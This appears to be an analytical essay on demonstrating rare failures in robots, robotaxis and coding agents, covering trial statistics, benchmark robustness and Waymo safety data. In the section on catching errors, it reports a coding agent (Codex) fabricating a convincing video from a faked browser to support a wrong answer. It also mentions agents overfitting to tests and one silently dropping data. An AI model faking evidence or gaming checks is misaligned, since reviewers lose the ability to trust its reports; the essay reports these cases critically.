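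The case for early deployment would look much weaker if robots kept needing the same amount of help per thousand jobs as their fleets grew, because the data would then not be improving them as Goldberg expects. In an encouraging early result from Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots, interventions per load fell by half when Physical Intelligence included Weave's own data in the model's initial training. The case would also look weaker if each new city or task took as much work as the first, because the company would only have postponed dealing with the long tail of rare cases. Profit in the original niche wouldn't rule this out, since a parcel sorter can pay for itself for years without getting any closer to working in a kitchen.

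## Does the lesson carry over to language-model agents? The two cases

In October 2025 Karpathy predicted that AI agents would need about a decade before they could do the work of an employee or an intern. He said they could not remember what users told them and were bad at operating computers. His timeline was a guess based on 15 years of watching AI forecasts, and many of his intuitions came from self-driving. His interviewer, Patel, doubted that cars were a good guide to software. Together they raised most of the arguments that both sides still use.

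### The case that software faces the same climb

Karpathy applies the march of nines only where failure has serious consequences, so he first had to argue that this is true of software. He exempted "vibe coding," his own term for describing a program to a model and accepting what it writes. A car crash can injure or kill people, but he thinks the harm from a mistake in production software is "almost unbounded."

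Patel said that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years, and that an agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make one much sooner, because it writes code all day. Running many copies shortens the wait further. If a company ran 1,000 agents and each made one serious mistake per seven years of operation, it would see one about every two and a half days.

Karpathy added that software engineering has more surface area than driving, which is one of the thousands of things people do. He also expects law, insurance and public opinion to slow agents down, as they have slowed robotaxis. He asked what the software equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be, but he didn't answer or estimate the delay. The comparison with robotaxis is therefore a reason to expect obstacles, but it gives little support for a figure of ten years.

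Some programmers who haven't worked on cars reach the same conclusion. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) writes that anyone who has built high-integrity software knows that each additional nine of reliability is as hard to reach as the one before. People see agents build a web browser that more or less works and assume that one that really works is only months away.

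If Gorman is right, the increase in work for each additional nine of reliability can't come only from friction, weather and pedestrians. But he is describing software that people wrote and checked themselves, and agents may change how much work a nine takes. He also cites a graph by the software author Steve McConnell in which total engineering effort is lowest at a certain level of bug removal. Past that point, finding another bug takes more effort than it saves, so a lot of commercial software presumably never needed the later nines.

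### What agents don't have to build

Patel's main objection was that self-driving teams spent much of their time on perception and common sense, which language models now provide. A current model can roughly interpret somebody waving cars down the road without any special training. Moving agents into a new line of work should then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Waymo expanded slowly at first and then into several cities at once, which suggests how different building a working driverless car can be from taking it to a new city.

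Karpathy was not sure he agreed. He said that nobody knows how much ability the models gain without work aimed at it, and that they still have a lot of gaps. But he conceded that a special-purpose system, such as one for driving a car, may be harder to build in one respect, because it isn't a by-product of a larger effort to build something general.

Patel also pointed out that a car has to react almost at once, which limits the size of its model. He guessed that the model has tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whereas an agent doing office work can respond more slowly and use a far larger one. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but that serving large models to everybody would also cause delays.

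Karpathy conceded more on cost. Another robotaxi requires another car, but another session with a language model requires only some computing. He replied that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," and that he would expect industry to adapt much faster. The million is a figure of speech. His concession concerns how quickly people can change and copy software, which is separate from how often it works, so making a thousand copies of an agent that fails one time in ten doesn't lower its failure rate.

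### Karpathy's view of coding agents in 2026

Karpathy soon changed his mind about the agents' usefulness. In October 2025 he had called them "net unhelpful" for nanochat, a small ChatGPT-style system he was writing, because they kept mistaking his unusual code for the standard version common online. Willison agreed that agents could not yet replace employees, but wrote that coding agents which run tools in a loop were already here. By January, The Decoder was reporting a "dramatic reversal." Karpathy had concluded that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex crossed a threshold of coherence in December. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since," with "a number of asterisks."

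Karpathy explained some of the caveats on the No Priors podcast in March. The headline of Ma (2026), *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reflects the enthusiastic part of that interview. In the Versolexis transcript, he also says that using an agent feels like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at once, and that it still sometimes returns something totally wrong. He had built an agent to run the lights, heating and security camera in his house, but had not given it his email or calendar, mainly because of security and privacy.

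Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, describes a bug in an app he built with an agent. The app matched payments to user accounts by email address, so it would fail for anyone who paid with one address and logged in with another. Testing with a single address would not have revealed the bug.

Karpathy joined Anthropic in May (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Two months earlier, he had said on No Priors that people inside AI labs feel pressure over what they say, so his later praise of Claude deserves somewhat less weight. But he changed his view before he took the job, and he still reports failures. *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a data map of the United States that he built with Claude Opus 5.5 in seven hours in November. The agent wrote 45,000 lines of code and combined data from 31 federal agencies,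 but it also silently dropped a few states and territories.

This is all consistent with the march of nines. Karpathy had found that an agent could write most of his code while a capable programmer watched, which is much less demanding than doing an employee's job unsupervised.

### Augmentation and automation

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group discussed earlier, call the two cases augmentation and automation. In augmentation, a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. In automation, the output is the final action, as when a customer-service agent issues a refund. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. They think human review is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes.

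A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two standards are. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, and checking an agent's attempt takes 10. The checker spots every failure and then does the job by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average job takes

10 + 60(1 − p) minutes

At a 90% success rate, the expected time is 16 minutes. At 50% it is 40 minutes, which still saves a third of the time, and the agent breaks even at about 17%. An agent that improved from 15% to 80% would go from wasting time to clearly saving it without reaching 90%, the first nine. So the change Karpathy noticed in December could have been very large for him and still provide little evidence about the later nines.

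Without a checker, the reliability an agent needs depends on the cost of failure. If a success saves work worth h and a failure costs a much larger amount L, automation is worthwhile only when the failure rate is below roughly h/L. The agent therefore needs about three nines of reliability if a failure costs as much as 1,000 jobs are worth, and six if it costs as much as a million. The number of nines needed grows with L, which is another form of Karpathy's point about unbounded harm.

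Real work doesn't always fit one of the two cases. Karpathy supervised the map, but most of the coding was probably closer to automation, because 45,000 lines in seven hours is more than 100 lines a minute, and nobody reads code that fast. O'Shei notes that checking every county's figures against the government's would be difficult.

That hardly matters for a map somebody made for fun. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) accepts unread code only for prototypes, personal software and cyberattacks, where somebody else bears the risk. For everything else, he thinks people have to understand what they own. If he is right, faster agents will leave companies waiting on their reviewers, and companies that stop reviewing will need agents with more nines of reliability, because reviewers will no longer catch the errors.

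### AI research as an early exception

Even a very unreliable agent can do some work unsupervised, because a test can check the results automatically. In March 2026 Karpathy had a coding agent run experiments overnight on a small language-model project (Kahn, 2026). He had been doing such work for two decades and had already tuned the project by hand, but the agent found improvements he had missed, including a setting he had forgotten.

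The agent can be wrong nearly all the time and still make progress. If each idea has a 1% chance of helping, and the ideas are independent, 300 of them give a 95% chance of at least one improvement. But the test has to be accurate. If it wrongly approves 1% of the bad ideas, about half of the ideas it approves will be bad. Karpathy expects agents in such loops to overfit to whatever the test measures, and says the method won't work where nobody can evaluate the result.

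This matters to the wider dispute because AI research contains many tasks that can be scored. Some forecasters therefore expect AI to speed up AI research before it is dependable in most other jobs. Some fear and others hope that this will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which better AI builds better AI. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he thinks AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. These are personal judgments, and their spread shows that the evidence so far does little to narrow the forecasts.

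The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, made a version of this argument against Karpathy's ten-year forecast. AI is already speeding up AI progress, so he sees no sense in expecting the ten years after 2025 to resemble the ten before. He also rejects Karpathy's view that progress needs improvements across the board. If one ingredient of a model, such as its architecture, were frozen at the standard of GPT-3 from 2020 and everything else were modernized, Mowshowitz clearly thinks the result would still be much better than GPT-3, because builders can make up for one weakness with more effort elsewhere.

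Karpathy's rule could still hold even if this objection is right and his date is wrong, since agents might finish the same ten years' worth of work in three. They would probably speed up some parts more than others. An agent can write a fix in minutes, but if a failure appears only when a real customer does something unusual, developers still have to wait for that to happen.

### Questions that evidence can answer

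Asking four narrower questions about a particular job is more useful than asking whether software is like driving. That question is too broad to settle, because a vibe-coded game and a bank's payment system are both software.

**Can somebody catch the errors before they do harm?** *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu felt uneasy, tried to reproduce the bug by hand, and found that the video came from an artificial browser set up to fake the result. Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu says the exercise still saved a great deal of time. But a reviewer who had relied on the agent's own evidence would have approved the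 wrong answer. A company could test how well its normal review catches such errors by planting known ones in agents' work, then recording how many the review finds and how long it takes.

It also helps if failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents with the same success rate. One always fails on the same kinds of task, while the other fails on different kinds each time. A company can send the first agent's hard cases to a person, but it has to check everything the second agent does or accept the losses.

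**Can mistakes be undone?** A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but can't make leaked Social Security numbers secret again. The relevant figure is the share of total damage that people can reverse, since one leak may matter more than a thousand harmless mistakes.

**Do errors compound?** The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. A model that starts a chain of tasks well tends to finish it well, but one early mistake can waste a whole run. Agents that build on their own output for hours have more opportunity for both. Researchers could test this by running the same long job many times, inserting an early error in half of the runs, and counting how many of those recover without help.

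**Does the tail shrink as models improve?** Patel's case depends on new models removing rare failures that nobody has worked on individually. Karpathy's experience in December fits this: he kept asking for larger pieces of code and couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. Rabanser and colleagues tested two years of releases, including models from mid-2026, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

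Karpathy also gives examples that look more like patching. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" and no longer do, but in April he said that leading models might still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, leaving the car at home. He thinks models improve fastest where training can check the answer and where labs have chosen to concentrate. If so, rare failures would decline sooner in coding than in work that depends on knowing when to ask a question. A fair test would run each new model on odd failures from real jobs that the labs have never seen. If these failures disappear as fast as the famous ones, agents have an advantage that self-driving teams lacked for most of their history, but if only the famous ones disappear, someone will have to find and fix the rest.

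## Do demonstrations and published success rates overstate what robots can do?

Brooks complains about extra takes, speed-ups and hidden operators in robot videos. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that a video's makers may also have arranged the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't yet do. Newman links to one very impressive clip with "a suspiciously large number of camera cuts," any of which could have removed a fumble or a person stepping in to help.

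A person steering the robot can be harder to spot. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus humanoid folding a shirt. A human hand was just visible at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's, and Musk said in a follow-up post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. The clip was fair evidence that the hardware could fold a shirt, but it showed nothing about the software, which many viewers would have thought they were judging.

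Public contests make it harder to show only a robot's successes, because the audience also sees the failures. The handful of videos Newman had watched from the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games included some impressive feats and a lot of spectacular failures. They also left out many of the difficulties that Newman expects a general-purpose robot to face, such as handling floppy materials and changing plans when a bolt is stuck. A contest can show how often robots fail at the chosen events, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would perform at other tasks.

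### Success rates from ten or twenty trials

Research papers are usually better evidence than videos because they report failures as well as successes. But most of their success rates come from very few trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on vision-language-action models, policies that follow written instructions. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per task, and none gave a confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results.

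*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found much the same in 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. Only 70 state a number of trials. Among the 39 that give the number of real-robot trials per task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10.

Even a perfect score in 20 trials leaves a lot of doubt about how reliable a robot is. A robot that truly succeeds 83% of the time will complete all 20 trials in about one of every 40 such tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a robot that fails about one time in six.

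Comparing two policies usually takes far more trials. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, each policy needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 60% and 70%, n is 356. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials.

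| What a lab wants to know | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| One policy's success rate, to within 20 points | 21 |
| One policy's success rate, to within 10 points | 93 |
| One policy's success rate, to within 5 points | 381 |
| Whether a 70% policy is better than a 50% policy | 93 for each |
| Whether a 70% policy is better than a 60% policy | 356 for each |

The first three rows assume a true success rate near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. A ten-point margin requires 93 trials, which Abuelsamen rounds up to 100 and recommends as the minimum for reporting a success rate. If a lab ran only 20 trials each of two policies with true success rates of 60% and 70%, the worse policy would score higher about one time in five.

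Overstated success rates come from choosing which results to report. Small samples alone don't cause them, since a 15-trial test is about as likely to come out too low as too high. Training a policy produces a series of checkpoints, versions saved at different stages, and a lab has to decide which one to use. Suppose it tests ten checkpoints 20 times each, and all ten have a true success rate of 70%. The best of them will score 17 out of 20 on average, or 85%. Reporting that score would overstate the policy's success rate by 15 points, even though no one cheated. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on 20 fresh trials would remove the bias.

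Published success rates can also be inflated across a whole field if teams publish only the methods that beat an older one. It is hard to tell by how much, because readers usually don't know how many other results a team discarded.

### Definitions of success and starting positions

A success rate also depends on what the testers count as a success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated for a few seconds, then put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Of the three team members watching, two called this a failure and one called it a success.

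Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that many papers don't define success. Abuelsamen found a definition in 98 of the 113 papers on robot hands, but no two were the same. In one paper on grasping, the robot had to hold an object 10 centimeters above the table for 20 seconds, while in another, half a second in simulation was enough. One team scored the same attempts under two sets of thresholds and got success rates nearly 20 percentage points apart. In a simulation of one robot handing an object to another, the 94% success rate included cases where the object passed through the giver's hand because the simulator had failed to resolve the collision.

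Partial credit gives more detail but can mislead. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that served a pancake in only 4 of 23 trials (17%), although it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. If picking up each spatula, flipping the pancake, lifting it and serving it all counted equally, the policy would score 68%. This would help an engineer decide what to fix, but anyone who mistook it for a success rate would overestimate how often the robot serves a pancake by a factor of four.

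Details of the room can matter even more than the scoring. One of the team's shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After somebody reorganized the lab, it failed all eight further trials from the same starting arrangements. A policy with a true success rate of 65% would fail every trial in only about one of every 4,400 sets of eight, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the failures. If the team had published only the first result, they would have reported it honestly, but it would no longer have held in the same lab.

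### Blind tests, larger samples and early stopping

Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that researchers write down the success criteria before testing, and report the starting conditions and the number of trials. They also suggest that the people who recorded the training demonstrations not run the tests, because they know how to set up the scene so that the robot succeeds. When researchers compare policies, the paper recommends alternating them within one session without telling the evaluator which one is running, because an evaluator who hopes the new policy will win could give it the benefit of the doubt in cases like the tipped cup.

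The Toyota Research Institute followed most of this advice in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which tested whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many others. The team ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and conditions. Evaluators ran the trials in random order without knowing which policy was in use, and they matched each starting scene to a reference image laid over the camera view. In total, the team analyzed 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

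Policies first trained on many tasks needed only a third to a fifth as much data on a new task to match policies trained on that task alone. But the team could detect many of the effects only because its samples were larger than usual, and it warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise." Even with 50 trials, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

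The Toyota team also had a separate group of people rescore about 27% of the real-world trials, and their verdicts on success differed from the originals in 2.3% of cases. That much disagreement hardly matters for a policy that succeeds half the time, but it would prevent a lab from establishing a success rate of 99.9%, however many trials it ran. The lab would need a clearer definition of success or an automatic way to check the result.

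Most labs can't run hundreds of real trials for every comparison. If they run 20, look at the result and run more when it is close, the rate of false alarms rises above 5%, because each look adds another chance of finding an apparent winner by luck. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows for repeated looks. Researchers set a maximum number of trials in advance, check the evidence after each pair of trials and can stop as soon as it is strong enough. If they reach the maximum without strong enough evidence, the result is inconclusive. The test needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

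Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit. Their method works like a series of bets that the new policy is better, starting with a stake of 1. After each pair of trials, the stake is multiplied by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the progress scores of the new and old policies, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, which depends on the earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the stake has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. Researchers can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. On existing data from real and simulated robots, this took up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size.

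These methods are useful for comparing policies but less useful for estimating a policy's success rate, because a test that stops after a dozen trials leaves a wide range of possible rates. They also can't show whether the policy would work in a different room.

### The same policies under changed conditions

Simulation makes it much easier to test how a changed scene affects a robot, because researchers can alter one thing and keep everything else the same. Many of these tests use LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored over 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0.0%. They kept making the same grasping movements after researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and behaved the same when the instructions were gibberish. They had apparently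 memorized sequences of movements, which was enough to score well on the standard tasks without understanding them.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a larger and less punishing test, with 10,030 tasks that vary conditions such as the camera, lighting, layout and wording. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports a newer policy's results on both the standard and the altered tasks. On tasks that test whether the robot pursues the right goal, the policy's success rate fell from 98% on the standard versions to 75% on the altered ones. That is a drop from 1.7 nines to 0.6, with more than twelve times as many failures. On the other three groups of tasks, its success rate fell by 15 to 22 points.

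Some changes affect a robot's success rate far more than others. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 succeeded 63% of the time with the mildest of three camera shifts and 29% with the most severe. Typing errors in the instructions also lowered its success rate, but rewording the instructions made almost no difference at any level of severity. When objects were added to the scene, its success rate rose from 72% at the mildest level to 81.5% at the most severe. People watching a video would probably not guess this pattern, because a person asked to pick up a cup would hardly notice that a camera had moved.

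There are fewer before-and-after results from other settings, but some of the drops are just as large.

| What researchers tested | Original result | Changed conditions | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, in *LIBERO-PRO* | Over 90% | New objects, positions, instructions and surroundings | 0% |
| Goal tasks, in *SimpleMemVLA* | 98% | Altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus | 75% |
| Long tasks, in *SimpleMemVLA* | 95% | Altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus | 73% |
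| Folding a real shirt, in Kress-Gazit and colleagues | 13 of 20 | Same starting positions, reorganized lab | 0 of 8 |
| Simulated two-handed grasps, in Abuelsamen | 54% | Another team's simulator, with less friction | About half as high |

These drops don't measure how often the robots would fail in a real kitchen. A benchmark's designers choose which changes to include and how severe to make them, and nobody knows how often each would occur in a customer's home. LIBERO-Plus also filtered its tasks and sorted them by how well four existing models did on them. A robot that fails whenever its camera moves could still be reliable in a factory that bolts the camera down.

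Simulated scores can also understate how well a real robot performs. Abuelsamen describes a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and in 47 of 50 trials of the same task on a real arm.

### Tests by outsiders

Independent testing on real robots would avoid many of these problems. In one attempt, RoboArena, evaluators at seven institutions ran hundreds of double-blind comparisons between pairs of policies, according to Abuelsamen. This setup makes it hard for a lab to tune its policy to one room. But RoboArena only ranks policies against one another and doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of trials for each policy, so its results can't show how much a published success rate was overstated.

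Arkhangelskiy's PhAIL benchmark instead compares AI models controlling a robot arm with a person steering the same arm remotely. The task is to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy trained four publicly available models, including ones from Physical Intelligence and Nvidia, on the same roughly 13 hours of demonstrations. Software chose which model ran next. The operator didn't know which model was running and could intervene only to stop the robot for safety.

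The best models took about seven times as long per item as a person controlling the same arm and gripper, so a video of them would have to be sped up about seven times to look as quick. Since the hardware was the same, most of the gap must come from the control software. This fits Russ Tedrake's point that today's hardware is very capable when a person controls it.

PhAIL also shows how much a robot's score can depend on the test setup and the scoring method. Moving the camera and a bin from the same side to opposite sides changed the completion rate of Nvidia's model by 22 points, more than the gap between that model and Physical Intelligence's. Four reasonable ways of scoring the same runs produced three different winners. A company could therefore choose a measure that put its model first without reporting anything false.

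PhAIL doesn't directly test whether the companies' own figures were too high, because it used a new task. Arkhangelskiy also used each model's default training settings, and the companies might have done better with careful tuning.

### Plausibility and rankings

Researchers can fairly answer some of this criticism by saying that they never meant their success rates as forecasts. Brooks, a critic of robot videos, says that people in a lab want to show that a new technique is plausible and promising. One success can be enough to show that. If no robot has ever tied a shoelace, a robot that does it once in 100 attempts is worth reporting, even though it isn't ready to sell.

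The Toyota team chose tasks hard enough for policies to succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. It could have raised or lowered the success rates by changing how widely the starting positions varied, so it considers the relative rates the most important result. A blind comparison in a single room can correctly identify the better training method even if neither success rate would hold elsewhere.

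It is less certain how well a ranking carries over to other conditions. In Toyota's simulations, policies trained on many tasks clearly beat the single-task policies on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. But Abuelsamen describes Bench2Dex, a simulated benchmark for robot hands, in which the best policy under normal conditions succeeded about half the time there, but only a fifth of the time under several changes at once, when it was no longer the best. A customer choosing between two robots would want to see them compared under conditions like the customer's own.

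The reply about plausibility also works only when people present the results as research. A company that uses a 95% success rate to attract customers or investors is implicitly forecasting. Readers need to know where the figure came from, including how many trials there were, who set up the scene and how often somebody helped.

### What researchers have measured

Overstatement has been measured well only in simulation, where a policy can lose 20 points or more when the scene changes. For real robots, the eight failed attempts at folding a shirt and the 22-point swing in PhAIL show that results can change a lot with the setup, but in neither case did an independent lab test a published rate. The claim that published rates for real robots are generally too high is still mostly an inference from small samples, selective reporting and this sensitivity to the setup. The evidence about videos is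 weaker still, because their makers rarely release the failed takes, and nobody can calculate a success rate without them.

A lab that reports a 90% success rate could test it directly by sending its policy and written success criteria to several outside labs with the same model of robot. Each outside lab would choose its own objects, lighting and camera positions within the stated operating domain, and record every trial and intervention. With about 200 trials in the original lab and 200 elsewhere, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80%. If most policies kept their scores, published rates would deserve more trust than videos do. If they typically lost 20 points, as in LIBERO-Plus, a customer would be right to treat a published 90% as closer to 70%.

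## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

A clean test record can't show that a robot never fails. It can only put a ceiling on the failure rate. Suppose the warehouse robot makes n picks without a failure. If its true failure rate is f and the picks are independent, the chance of such a run is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The ceiling is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%, since at any higher failure rate a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

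f ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a robot completes n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that it succeeds at least 99% of the time therefore takes about 300 picks without a failure, and showing 99.99% takes about 30,000. The 10 or 20 trials common in research papers are too few to show even 90%.

A single failure raises the ceiling to about 4.7/n, because the tester has to solve for the chance of seeing either no failures or one:

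(1 − f)ⁿ + nf(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

| Success rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |
| 99.99% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | About 63,000 |

At 1,000 picks a shift, 30,000 picks take six working weeks. A robot that is exactly 99.99% reliable would average three failures over those picks and have only a 5% chance of finishing without one. To have an 80% chance of passing, a robot would need to fail only about once in 134,000 picks, which is about one-thirteenth of the 1 in 10,000 failure rate that 99.99% reliability allows.

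The problem of repeated looks also arises when a tester plans 30,000 picks, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,000 picks. If the tester can extend the test this way, a robot with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) raises the same problem with ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles that uses the zero-failure formula to set a test distance. If a car does something hazardous during the test, engineers may have to modify it and start a new test.

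### Miles, injuries and deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied these formulas to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. For every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes.

| What a developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
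| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures to measure any failure rate to within 20%. Rarer failures take longer to accumulate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

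Waymo's fleet has since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By late October, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company Alphabet, had said the total was above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

That is plenty of driving to judge injuries on city streets. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 1,020 or so for human drivers over the same distance. They also imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Luck can't plausibly explain gaps that large. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and outside researchers can repeat the calculation.

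At the 2013 rate, however, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the minimum in the table. One death would raise the minimum to 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries.

Waymo may need fewer than 11 billion miles, because that figure assumes a car only 20% safer than a human driver. If Waymo's death rate were 80% below the human rate, roughly matching its reduction in injuries, 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that its rate is lower. The human benchmark would also have to come from similar roads. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get little or no snow.

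Minor crashes give much quicker feedback. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that Waymo's cars have 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes of any severity per million miles. They would therefore have 96 crashes within 15 to 20 million miles, and they drive millions of miles a week. If a software update made minor crashes much more common, Waymo could probably tell within weeks.

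But we can't estimate the death rate by scaling down the rate of minor crashes. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies widely by type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Its death rate will depend on which types of crash kill people, and data on minor crashes provide little information about that.

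### An older limit from software engineering

Engineers who build flight-control software faced a harsher version of this problem decades earlier. Their usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of testing with a thousand copies running nonstop.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why shorter tests help so little. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of s more clean hours is

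t / (t + s)

A thousand hours of operation without a failure therefore justify expecting a 50% chance of getting through the next thousand without one, and a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the next billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practice and experience with earlier products, and found that it could not make up a gap that large.

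Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a company can't avoid lengthy testing by having several teams write the same program separately and running all the versions together. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny number, but that number is wrong if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Showing that they don't would take about as much testing as showing directly that failures are rare.

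Four nines (99.99% success) on a warehouse pick is a far easier target. The robot can make 30,000 picks in 240 hours. If each attempt were an hour-long household chore, 100 robots working around the clock would need 12 or 13 days for the same number of attempts. So the 1993 results don't rule out demonstrating four nines by testing, although they do apply to a home robot that must almost never injure anyone.

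Testers also usually have some idea of how reliable a system is before they test it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach considers only the miles a car has driven. Its author would ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the warehouse robot fails once in 100,000 picks, and think that otherwise it fails once in 1,000. After only 3,000 picks without a failure, they should be 99.4% sure. But if the alternative is one failure in 5,000 picks, the same test should make them only 94% sure. A short test can be enough when the engineers' initial judgment was good, but it can't check that judgment.

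### Why real trials count for less

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that future conditions will match the test, and that the machine stays the same. Real tests usually don't fully meet any of these assumptions.

Suppose the 30,000 picks come from 300 boxes, each holding 100 similar items. If m is the number of items in a box and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a box, the picks are worth roughly

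n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 2,750, so a clean run would support three nines at best.

Field data show this kind of clustering for some companies. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed records of cars leaving autonomous mode during California road tests from 2017 to 2019. The variance in monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, but close to the expected level for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly each month, but once they allowed for the extra variance, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. These events were not crashes, and their clustering may partly reflect changes in routes or the fleet.

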